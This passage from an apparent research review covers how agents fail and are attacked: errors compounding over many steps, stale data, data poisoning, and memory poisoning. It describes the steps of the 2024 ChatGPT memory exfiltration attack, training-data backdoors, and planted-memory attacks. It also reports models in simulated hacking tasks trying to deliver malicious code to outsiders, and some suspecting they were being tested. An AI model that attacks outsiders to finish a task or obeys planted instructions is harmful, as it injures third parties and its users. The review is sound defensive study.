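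They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour was common. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's result is only partly reassuring, because the main reason it gave for not trying was practical difficulty. Astra's rate is hard to interpret, because it wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

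Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they were more likely to suspect a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

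### What would show how far conversation predicts conduct

In the results of Rodríguez and colleagues, a model's rank for refusals in conversation is only weakly related to its rank with tools. Their published rates give a rank correlation of about 0.24, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship, but a sample of eight models is too small to be conclusive.

A larger experiment could use several dozen models, including the strongest commercial ones with their reasoning switched on. Each would get identically worded requests with and without tools, and with and without an instruction to act. Harmless versions of the requests would reveal which models looked safe only because they avoided tools. Researchers would then use half of the models to work out how behavior with tools varies with refusals in chat, and use that relationship to predict how the other half behave with tools.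 If the predictions were accurate, developers could screen new models with conversational tests; otherwise, they would have to test each agent with its tools.

The experiment should also include long tasks in a sealed environment, starting from records of real work so that they look less like tests. When a harmful shortcut becomes available, researchers would ask one copy of the model whether taking it is acceptable, let a second copy continue the task without being asked, and have a third answer the question and then continue. If answering first prevented the harm, developers could make agents safer by having them answer such a question before risky actions. If the third copy took the shortcut as often as the second, its stated judgement would be of little use as a safeguard.

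### Reliability over many steps

An agent with good judgement can still fail through ordinary mistakes. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent and can't be corrected, it will complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To complete 95% of such tasks, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

An agent's ability to notice and repair its mistakes can matter as much as its accuracy on single steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance of a lasting mistake at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). At 99% success per step, repairing half of the mistakes raises the chance of completing 50 steps from 61% to 78%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 95%.

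If the inbox agent misspells a search term, it gets no results and can try again, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. If such calls were spread randomly across runs, about a third of 50-call runs would contain at least one.

An agent's mistakes aren't independent. If an agent is perfect on half of its tasks and has a 98% success rate per step on the other half, its average success rate per step is 99%. It completes about 68% of 50-step tasks, compared with 61% if every step had a 99% chance of success, because its mistakes are concentrated in fewer tasks. Dependence also makes recovery harder, since the false belief that caused a mistake can lead the agent to approve it when checking its work. Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar in Mythos 5. The longer it worked on the task, the more likely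 it was to describe the maintainer as simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

Persistence after failure can cause harm. Each of the 100 simulated hacking challenges began with a summary of failed attempts, and attacking an outsider was another way to get the hidden data. An agent that keeps looking for a way around each obstacle will complete more tasks, but it may complete some of them in ways its user would have forbidden. Evaluators who measure only the completion rate would count those runs as successes.

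## Whether bad data does more harm when a system acts on it

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still do damage if its data is wrong. Besanson (2026) argues in *SARC-DQ* that bad data is worse for agents because a chatbot that reads an out-of-date price writes a wrong sentence, while an agent places a wrong order and loses money. But a person who believes the chatbot's sentence will place the same order, so the difference depends on how often that person would notice the error and how many more decisions an agent makes in the same time.

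### Data checked in advance and data fetched during a task

In conventional machine learning, most data-quality work happens before anyone uses the model. A team collects examples, labels them, and checks that the labels are right and the examples cover the situations in which the model will be used. After release, the team watches for drift, a change in the world that makes the training data unrepresentative.

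These checks often miss problems. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners from nine organisations, held between April and June 2026. One engineer worked on laser scans of roads, which people label by hand. There are too many labels to check, so the team trains a model on them and re-examines the scans on which it does unusually badly. This finds many mistakes, but the model has learned from the same kind of labels, so it can make the same mistakes as the labellers, and the team then misses them. Another participant, who analysed car crashes, found that the most severe ones destroy the recording equipment, so the data lacked the crashes that account for most deaths.

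An agent that manages a shop's stock gets much of its data while it works. It might take a stock count from a database, a price from a supplier's website and a delivery date from an email, then order goods without anyone having reviewed the combination. A chatbot with search also combines unreviewed data, but a person reads its answer before anything happens. Errors in fetched data are much easier to fix than errors a model learned in training, because correcting the source also corrects the next decision.

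### Which measures of quality carry over

Data that is good enough for exploratory analysis may not be good enough for automated decisions, because quality depends on the intended use, as Fadlallah, Mubrarak and colleagues note in *An Agentic Retrieval Framework for Autonomous Context-Aware Data Quality Assessment* (2026). ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning, provides shared terms for the dimensions of quality. Accuracy and consistency apply to agents with little change, since a wrong stock count is wrong whoever reads it, but other dimensions need more adapting.

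For an agent, completeness depends on each tool reply as well as on the dataset. In an example from *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026), an agent asks a database how many accounts were reachable from a particular account in March. The database returns its default page of 100 rows and reports a total of 343. Without the total, the agent might answer "100", and a more capable model could not supply the missing fact. Even with the total, the agent cannot answer some questions exactly from this reply. If 12 of the 100 rows meet a further condition, the number among all 343 lies anywhere between 12 and 12 + (343 − 100) = 255.

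An agent's data can go out of date in seconds as well as months. A browser agent reads a page, decides what to do, and then clicks on a page that may have changed in the meantime. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) traces this to the agent's inability to check the page and act on it in a single step, and proposes checking for relevant changes immediately before each action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, add that blocking an action after any change is too crude. The stock agent should stop if the price has changed since it last looked, but it can continue if someone has only corrected the spelling of the product's name.

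Interpreting data across systems is difficult because people know a great deal about their data that no database records. INFORMS's *Context is Key* (2026), an opinion piece from a professional society for operations research, gives the example of the number 47392, which might identify a customer in one system, an account in another and a contact in a third. An analyst at the company knows whether these are the same person, but an agent needs an explicit rule. Zhang cites a study in which giving models a short document defining a business's measures made their database queries 17 to 23 percentage points more accurate. The study used a single dataset, and its result should apply equally to a chatbot that answers questions from a database.

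The INFORMS article goes much further and blames data for the failure of most agents in production. Its evidence comes largely from surveys by companies such as UiPath and Blue Prism, which sell automation software, and Informatica, which sells data-management software. In Informatica's survey, 43% of organisations named data quality and readiness as their main obstacle to success with AI, but the question was about AI in general. These surveys record what managers believe, and the companies running them sell remedies. None of the figures compares agents with chatbots on the same data, so they are weak evidence that bad data does more harm in agents.

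### What practitioners say has changed

Participants interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues repeatedly raised provenance. One said that "any data without lineage is not trustable", and another wanted to trace each decision back to the model and from there to the data. A third distrusted agents' outputs because "I don't know where it comes from". Tracing is harder with agents because the information that shaped a decision may have existed only in the agent's context and not in any dataset. Participants had begun to treat that context, and anything an agent saves for later, as data that needs managing, but no role in their organisations was responsible for it.

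A senior AI lead in the telecoms group said that AI leaves some data problems unchanged in principle, and that manual approval of access to data "didn't work before, but it certainly doesn't work going forward". Slow approval was already a problem when people made the requests, and agents need decisions in real time.

The interviews are better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often problems occur. Nine of the 16 interviewees worked in the car industry or other safety-critical AI. Only three discussed agent memory in depth, because the interviewees' organisations had only just started using agents.

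### Defects that raise no error

A price that is 120 days old is still a valid number. Only the date attached to it reveals the problem, and a tool may return the price without the date. Besanson tested what agents do with defects of this kind. The agent had to order stock for one period before it knew the demand, and the cheapest order depended on the unit price. Besanson compared the agent's order on a corrupted price with its order on the true price, using the same demand for both:

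ℓ = C(q′) − C(q)

Here q′ is the order based on the corrupted price, q is the order based on the true price, C is each order's final cost, and ℓ is the loss. An order counted as materially wrong if it raised the cost by at least 0.5%.

Corrupted prices led to materially wrong orders in 60% of episodes with Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest of four Claude models tested, and in 62% with Claude Fable 5, the most expensive at about 15 times the price. None of the four models ever flagged a problem with the data.

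In a small pilot on Claude Sonnet 5, an agent given a basic prompt hardly considered the price when it ordered. Stale prices therefore caused no wrong orders, though the agent ordered badly even with correct data. Besanson calls this the "incompetence shield", because the agent was protected from wrong prices only by being bad at the task. With a prompt that explained the ordering policy, it followed the price closely, and stale prices caused wrong orders in 42% of cases.

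The more expensive models did no better, which is unsurprising because the agents never saw the date and nobody can tell a price's age from the number alone. A buyer might remember what the supplier charged last week, but that knowledge comes from outside the record. Besanson concludes only that a bigger model cannot recover information it never receives. The proposed remedy is a gate, software that reads the date and other metadata before the agent acts and replaces a bad value with a known good one.

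The gate caught every stale price, while a checker that saw only the values caught none. Neither caught a silent change of units, as when a price per box replaces a price per item. That defect accounted for 83% of the money the gate could have recovered, so across all the defects together the gate recovered nothing. Three of the four main predictions Besanson registered in advance failed as originally stated. Without the gate, stale prices cost an average of $134, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of $32 to a loss of $305, so a high rate of wrong orders doesn't establish a large loss. The experiment used a single invented task and models from one company.

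Agents do somewhat better when the record contains a clue. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) replayed tasks to five agents, changing one tool result each time. In one task, the user asked for India's latest population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure with the year attached. Three agents presented it as current, and two gave a 2024 figure instead. On average, the agents handled 5 of 10 stale-data cases correctly, compared with 8.6 to 10 of 10 for each type of visible fault, such as a timeout or a refused permission. For the weakest agent, retrying fixed every timeout but did almost nothing for stale data, because a retry usually returns the same old record. These rates are rough because there were only ten invented cases for each fault.

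A more capable model can also make better use of a clue that data is wrong. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), agents solved mathematical problems with tools that sometimes returned false results. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for a Claude Haiku model and from 100% to 82% for a more capable Sonnet model. A mathematical agent can recalculate a suspicious answer, whereas the ordering agents had nothing to recalculate. Data-analysis agents fall in between. Recalculating a total can expose an altered number, but not a swapped label that attaches the right amount to the wrong customer. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), such agents had success rates of 0.92 to 0.99 with sound tools, which dropped by 0.26 to 0.39 when the tools silently returned corrupted results.

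### Noisy tools and noisy users

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added two kinds of noise to existing benchmarks of tool use and search, then tested 24 models on them. User noise included vague, contradictory and rambling requests. Tool noise included failed calls, missing data and misleading results. Every task remained solvable. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%, and tool noise lowered it more than user noise did. On one benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 without noise, 0.72 with user noise and 0.61 with tool noise.

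According to Wang and colleagues, tool noise does more damage than user noise because a model can often guess what a badly worded request means from its general knowledge of language, but a tool result may be its only evidence about the state of the world. Models with extended reasoning were no more robust overall, and they tended to treat noise as an important clue and build an elaborate argument on it. Since user noise affects chatbots too, the extra damage from tool noise gives some reason to expect bad data to harm agents more. But the study didn't compare agents with chatbots directly, because every system in it used tools. The researchers also tuned the noise to disrupt a strong model, so the 20.8% figure doesn't describe ordinary use.

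Failed tool calls did the most damage in this benchmark, although the agents tested by Mazumder and Lia handled them well. Much of the disagreement probably comes from scoring. An agent that reports "the database is down" and stops has handled the fault correctly by Mazumder and Lia's rules, but Wang and colleagues counted finished tasks, so it would fail by their measure. A reported failure usually costs a shop less than an unreported one, because somebody then knows there is a problem.

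### What a stale record costs

Suppose a shop makes 1,000 stock queries, 2% of them return a stale record, and each error that nobody catches costs £500. The expected loss is

L = N × s × (1 − c) × k

where N is the number of queries, s the share that hit a stale record, c the share of those that someone or something catches, and k the cost of an uncaught error. A reader who catches 80% of the 20 stale records misses four, for a loss of £2,000. An unattended agent that catches 20% misses 16, for a loss of £8,000. The table adds three variations.

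| Arrangement | Share caught | Errors missed | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person reads a chatbot's answer | 80% (assumed) | 4 | £2,000 |
| Unattended agent | 20% (assumed) | 16 | £8,000 |
| Unattended agent that sees the record's date | 50% (average found by Mazumder and Lia) | 10 | £5,000 |
| Unattended agent that sees only the value | 0% (as Besanson found) | 20 | £10,000 |
| Agent that catches 20%, then a person who catches 80% of the rest | 84% | 3.2 | £1,600 |

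Researchers have measured only one of the inputs, the agent's catch rate, and only roughly. None of the studies above measured how often a person reading a chatbot's answer notices a stale record, so the 80% catch rate for people is a guess and could be far too high. A person who reads 1,000 routine answers will probably stop checking most of them, and if the catch rate fell to 20%, the chatbot would cost the shop as much as the unattended agent does.

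The 2% is also an assumption. Besanson cites a 2017 study in which 47% of newly created records contained at least one critical error, but that figure covers errors of every kind and doesn't show how many would affect a particular query. The £500 is invented, and it hides another step, since a stale record does no harm if the price hasn't changed much. Besanson's formula includes that step:

P(wrong action) ≤ ερ(1 − ds)

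Here ε is the chance that the data contain a serious defect, ρ is an upper limit on the chance that such a defect materially changes the action, d is the chance that the gate detects the defect, and s is the chance that the gate then supplies a correct value (s does not stand for staleness here). With ε at 2%, ρ at 60% and no gate, at most 12 of the 1,000 queries would lead to a wrong order, for a loss of at most £6,000.

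Neither formula depends on whether software or a person places the order. In the invented example, the agent costs four times as much only because it catches fewer errors, and adding a reviewer makes it cheaper than the chatbot. An agent may also raise N by making thousands of queries that no employee would have had time for. However, if the dates are available to it, software can check the date on every record, a task that would bore a person.

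### When a false value is an attack

An old price may be a data-quality problem (a clerical mistake) or a security problem (a supplier's fraud), and the agent will place the same order in either case. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would miss a false price, just as it would have missed the false address in the invoice theft.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested such a filter on an agent's store of past conversations. The filter caught 83% of hidden instructions but none of 360 plain false statements. One of these gave the user's playlist count as 15 when she had 20. The filter could have rejected it only if it already had the correct count.

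Chatbots are vulnerable to the same trick. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) took real search results for 225 products and replaced the leading brand in some of the pages with an invented one. They then asked 12 models for recommendations. With the top three pages altered, the models recommended the fake brand in 13% to 74% of cases. When only the top page was altered, the two most vulnerable models recommended it in 27% of cases, but the same page had little effect lower in the results. Telling the models to be sceptical increased the commercial models' rate of recommending the fake brand by an average of 24 percentage points.

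*Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that false reviews containing no command steered models' choices about as often as injected instructions did. None of these systems could buy anything, so false data can be persuasive without an agent. An agent with a payment card would remove the shopper's chance to question an unfamiliar brand before the purchase.

### Poisoning the training data or planting one page

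An attacker can also corrupt a model before anyone uses it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training text to plant a backdoor, which would make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models. In a separate experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

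This attack differs from planting a web page more in the attacker's timing and aim than in the amount of text, since 250 documents is a small number.

| | Poisoning training data | Planting a web page | Changing one record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker has to do | Get documents into the training set before training starts | Publish a page that ranks near the top for the right search | Gain write access, or submit a false entry that the system accepts |
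| Amount needed | About 250 documents in the tests by Souly and colleagues | One page, if it ranks first | One record |
| Who is affected | Any user of the model whose text contains the trigger | Anyone whose request brings up the page | Anyone whose task uses the record |
| How the attacker learns whether it worked | By testing the model after its release | By asking a similar system the same question | By watching for the resulting order or payment |
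| How the defender undoes it | Retrains the model, or trains it further on clean data | Blocks the page or waits for it to fall in the rankings | Corrects the record and traces the actions based on it |

The results aren't comparable, because producing gibberish after a trigger is a different outcome from promoting a fake brand. Still, influencing one particular decision is clearly easier at run time. The attacker can write a page, see whether it works and revise it the next day. Luo and Chen found that more than half of the top-ranked pages in their searches came from forums, blogs and similar sites, where any account holder can post. Training-time poisoning suits an attacker who wants to reach many users at once and can wait.

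### Provenance as a security measure

A content filter can't recognise a false statement, but a system can record where each statement came from and favour trusted sources. Karunanidhi tested this defence in a product that ranks stored items by how closely they match the question, with a bonus for trusted sources. The bonus could offset a similarity advantage of at most 0.175. The false statements had an advantage of 0.32, simply because their wording resembled the question, so the defence made no measurable difference.

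A larger bonus worked by shutting out untrusted sources almost completely. In a test where most untrusted material was harmless, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answer itself came from an untrusted source, the system found none of the relevant evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. A stock agent with the same rule would ignore a genuine supplier's notice of a price rise as well as a fraudster's false price list. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for each kind of source instead, but hasn't built this.

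Provenance shows who supplied a value but not whether it is true, since a trusted employee can mistype a price and a stranger can report one correctly. An agent can also obscure where information came from. If it saves a summary of a stranger's email, the summary may appear to come from the agent itself.

A further check is corroboration, which means confirming that independent sources agree. Zendel and colleagues told models to look for independent support before ruling out a business on safety grounds, which removed most of the effect of the false reviews. The attackers in that test hadn't adapted to the rule, and a real attacker could post several matching reviews under different names. For payments and orders, a shop can often do better by checking a value against a source that outsiders can't edit, such as a signed contract.

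### Comparing a chatbot and an agent on identical defects

No study has yet given a chatbot and an agent the same flawed records and measured the harm from each, but researchers could do this in a working purchasing department. They would take real records, introduce known defects, and randomly assign orders to four arrangements: a buyer working alone, a buyer who reads a chatbot's answer, an agent whose orders a buyer approves, and an agent working unattended. The chatbot and the agents would run on the same model and use the same tools. Only half of the records would show their date and source. Most of the records would be sound, so that researchers could also count false alarms and buyers wouldn't expect a defect in every record.

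The main measures would be money lost per 1,000 orders and the time it took someone to discover each mistake. If the unattended agent lost far more than the chatbot but the agent with a buyer's approval did not, the missing check would be the cause. If all four arrangements lost about the same on records without a date, better record-keeping would reduce losses in all of them, and autonomy would affect losses mainly by changing the number of orders. The hardest result to dismiss would be an agent that lost more even when a buyer approved its orders. That could happen if people examine a finished order less carefully than an answer they still have to act on.

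## How memory and teams of agents make errors and attacks last and spread

Correcting a wrong price in a database doesn't correct the copy an agent has already saved in its notes, or the copy it has passed to a second agent.

### How an agent's memory works

A model's context normally disappears when a session ends. Agent memory survives because software keeps it in a store outside the model, such as a folder of notes or a database. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe it with two operations:

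Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

After session t, the update U combines the old store Mₜ₋₁ with τₜ, a record of the session that includes the request, the tool calls and their results. At the start of a session, the retrieval step ρ searches the store for entries cₜ that seem relevant to the user's request xₜ. The software adds those entries to the context, where the model reads them along with the request and everything else. In the invoice theft, the word "invoices" in the user's Thursday request retrieves the false address that the agent saved on Monday.

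Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four events that lead an agent to write a memory:

- Some text explicitly tells the agent to remember something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save useful information, and it comes across something that seems useful.
- The context fills up or the session ends, and the agent saves a summary.
- The agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a procedure to reuse.

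In the last three cases the model decides what to write, so a stranger can influence the memory without giving a command. Saved procedures are the riskiest entries because the agent carries them out, while saved facts only inform its reasoning. Dash and colleagues found that current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from, and that agents treat whatever they retrieve as trusted knowledge.

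A saved address can be wrong because the accounts department has moved again since the agent saved it, because the agent misread a genuine email, or because an attacker sent the email to plant the address. The invoices go to the wrong place in every case, but the remedies differ. An outdated address needs replacing when newer information arrives, and a misread one needs checking against the original email. To keep out planted addresses, the software has to restrict whose statements the agent may save.

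Errors made while writing to memory can make an agent fail later tasks. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested a store that extracts facts from each session. They replaced hand-written extraction rules with an LLM, with no attacker involved and no change in the facts. Success on IT tasks that required several remembered facts fell from 100% to 40% because the LLM missed facts that the rules had caught.

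### Memories that have gone out of date

People rarely announce that something they once said no longer holds. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. In one, a user says he cycles to work every day, and months later he mentions that he has broken his leg. The researchers placed both remarks in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens and then asked three separate questions. They asked whether the user still cycled to work, requested a maintenance plan for the bike as if he did, and requested a commuting plan without mentioning the bike or the leg.

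Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing system, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. When both remarks concerned the same thing, such as the city where the user lived, Gemini recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but corrected a question that assumed the old fact only 30% of the time. When it had to work out a consequence, as with the broken leg, those figures fell to 69% and 14%. A few of the expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, the expected answer is that a user who finds a scorpion in his boot during a spell of dry heat has moved away from Portland, but he could be on holiday.

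LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems tested, retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but still answered 99% of those questions wrongly. The old entry was still stored as if it were current. When a new remark arrived, LightMem found the entry that the remark made obsolete in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating.

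Chao and colleagues built a prototype that decides which older entries are no longer valid whenever it saves something new. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. It did worst on questions that gave no hint of a change, scoring 32% and 43% on the two types of scenario, compared with 71% and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those questions most resemble an agent's work, because users who assign a task seldom ask whether the agent's notes are still true.

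In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of an obsolete fact. They gave two open-weight models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the obsolete fact took the place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every error repeated the obsolete fact.

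However, many of the "current" facts were false. For example, the models had to say that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the obsolete statement named the true author, Beaumarchais. The models may have preferred what they had learned in training, which wouldn't happen with a customer's change of address. Repeating the test with invented people and places would show whether they did.

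### When an agent acts on the wrong memory

The models in both of those studies only answered questions, so outdated memory is a problem for chatbots too. Mishra and Mishra tested agents that had to act. In one session, a user and a customer-support agent agree on a refund. In a later session the amount changes, and in a third the agent has to pay it. The researchers checked that the amount appeared only in memory, and without memory the agents almost never succeeded.

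When GPT-4.1-mini used a store that retrieves passages similar to the request, the retrieved text contained the correct latest value in 55 tasks. The agent acted on that value in 30 tasks and ignored it in 25. The true number ignored is probably somewhat lower, because software judged this by looking for the exact value in the agent's tool calls. A person checked 100 such judgements and found seven cases where the software had missed the agent using the value, often in a different format, and none where it had wrongly counted the value as used. In the agents' records, old and new values often appeared together with no dates to tell them apart, which may explain the failures.

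Memory stores that overwrite old values avoided most of this problem. Across three models and three kinds of work, agents using the similarity search succeeded on 30% to 95% of tasks with changed facts. They succeeded on 70% to 100% with a list of facts that the software updated, and on 80% to 100% with a summary rewritten after each session.

Mishra and Mishra also measured the harm from stale records directly, by comparing success rates with clean and corrupted memory. They added stale records at a rate of 30% to the customer-support tasks. Success fell by 25 percentage points with a store that combined the fact list and the similarity search, and by 20 points with the fact list alone. Only the 25-point drop remained statistically significant after they corrected for the many comparisons they had made (adjusted p = 0.030). The result is reasonable evidence that stale memories cause wrong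 actions, but it is a poor guide to how often they do, because the test used one small model, one kind of work and ten sequences of tasks per setting.

Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, showed the opposite problem. Given full transcripts of the earlier sessions, it completed 75% of the refund tasks, while the three models in the main study completed all of them. In the failures, it quoted the right amount but declined to pay because it could trace the record only to its own messages repeating the user's claims. Mishra and Mishra consider this arguably correct, since a fraudster could raise a refund in the same way.

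### The attack on ChatGPT's memory in 2024

OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). By then the security researcher Johann Rehberger had used it to steal conversations from the Mac app. His account, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, describes these steps:

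1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contains the attacker's instructions.
2. ChatGPT follows them and saves a memory. The memory tells it to put an image from the attacker's server in its replies, with the user's words added to the image's address.
3. The user later starts a new conversation, and the software adds the memory to the context.
4. ChatGPT includes the image in each reply. The app requests it from the attacker's server, and the request delivers the conversation. The image is invisible, so the user notices nothing.

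In May 2024, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that web pages could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June he showed that an attacker could steal later conversations, and in September OpenAI changed the app to stop them from being sent out through images. After that fix, a web page could still plant a memory, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats as an outsider tampering with trusted storage.

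ChatGPT had very little autonomy in this attack. It answered one message at a time, and a person read every reply. A company that ranked its systems by autonomy alone would have put it near the bottom. But a far more autonomous agent without memory would have leaked only the session in which it read the page. Memory extended the theft to every later conversation, even unrelated ones, and having a person present didn't help because the theft wasn't visible. The attack also needed a way to send data out, which it got by loading an image, an ability few people would have thought of as agency.

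### What an attacker needs in order to plant a memory

Results on memory poisoning depend heavily on what the researchers let the attacker do. In some early studies, the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker could only send the agent requests. That is realistic for an agent that many people share, but a personal assistant takes requests only from its owner. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) criticise both assumptions in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, where the attacker can only send the user an email or a calendar invitation.

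The researchers tested 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four models, and the agents stored about 98% of the planted messages. When the user later made an ordinary request on the same subject, the agents acted as the attacker wanted about 60% of the time. In one scenario, which closely resembles the invoice theft, an email reports that a colleague has a new address, and the agent later writes to the attacker. The models were small or inexpensive, and the later request always matched the planted message, so the 60% figure does not predict how often the attack would work in a busy inbox. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly assumes that the attacker knows the likely subject of a future request but not its wording.

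Dash and colleagues also assumed an outside attacker who knew neither the model nor the contents of its memory. Their attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, succeeded 50.46% of the time on average. Agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to attack. This creates a tradeoff for developers, because readily writing and retrieving memories is also what makes memory useful.

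Yang and colleagues followed a single planted instruction through long series of tasks. The attacker acted only once, placing the instruction in a tool result in the first session. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five memory systems. They then gave another model a description of the memory system and had it refine the attacker's wording by practising on similar tasks.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved the planted text | Share of those in which it obeyed | All later tasks affected | All later tasks affected after refinement |
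| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 90% | 23% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 86% | 24% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 65% | 24% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 23% | 8% | 9% |

The fourth column is the product of the two before it (for A-MEM, 0.90 × 0.23 ≈ 0.21). Agents using A-MEM and Graphiti were equally likely to obey the planted text once they had read it, but Graphiti retrieved it much less often. Graphiti stores whole sessions but returns only short facts drawn from them, which can leave out the instruction. The memory's design therefore made a large difference, even with the same model.

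The planted text also spread to other memory entries. An agent that obeys it may save a record of what it did, and when the agent later retrieves that record, the action looks like established practice. After refinement, in 63% of the tasks where A-MEM returned planted text, at least some of that text came from entries written or altered after the original attack, so deleting the first entry would not have removed all of it.

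A memory that already held ordinary conversations offered some protection. When Yang and colleagues first loaded the memory stores with about 48 such conversations and mixed different kinds of work, the attack affected 0% to 5.3% of later tasks. Because each series contained many tasks, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of the series with Memora. Tests that begin with an empty memory probably overstate the danger of any one message to an established user. However, that user will also receive many more messages than the single one in the test.

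Like the filter that Karunanidhi tested, GPT-5.4-mini was much better at spotting commands than false statements. When Torres and colleagues asked it to look for prompt injections, it caught 85% of messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that politely stated a false fact. They had more success when they scored each message for its source and possible harm before the agent saved it, then screened memories again on retrieval. With the strictest version of this defence, attacks succeeded on average less than 12% of the time against three of the models and 20% against the fourth, with little loss of usefulness. However, the attackers didn't know about the defence. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that defences applied when an agent saves a memory are much less effective against attacks that go beyond planting a plainly corrupt entry. Yang and colleagues explain that some entries do harm only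 when the agent retrieves them together.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents in a team read one another's messages and files, so a false statement can pass from one agent's output into another's context. A team can also do harm when every message is accurate, if each agent treats a problem as another agent's responsibility.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The single agent wrote the whole program, while the team's manager divided the work into eight parts, one for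 each coder.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview (3 points) and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other four models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on different work.

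Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term the social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané used in 1968 to explain why people are slower to help in an emergency when others are present. Coders in the teams kept to their own parts. They were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task was about 24 percentage points. It shrank to about 4 after the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, so these behaviours explained 84% of the gap.

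That figure is somewhat uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged from the transcripts whether each behaviour had occurred, and it had access to each program's performance, which may have biased its judgements. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The evidence on remedies is stronger, because the researchers chose which teams got them. Group chat, reviews by other agents, reviews focused on safety, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This brought teams back to the single agent's level on the sepsis task with every model. On the recommender task, it brought teams within a few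 points of that level with every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The benefit can't have come just from mentioning safety, because telling every coder it was responsible for safety did not reliably help. All the models were versions of Claude, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

### Agents that serve different people

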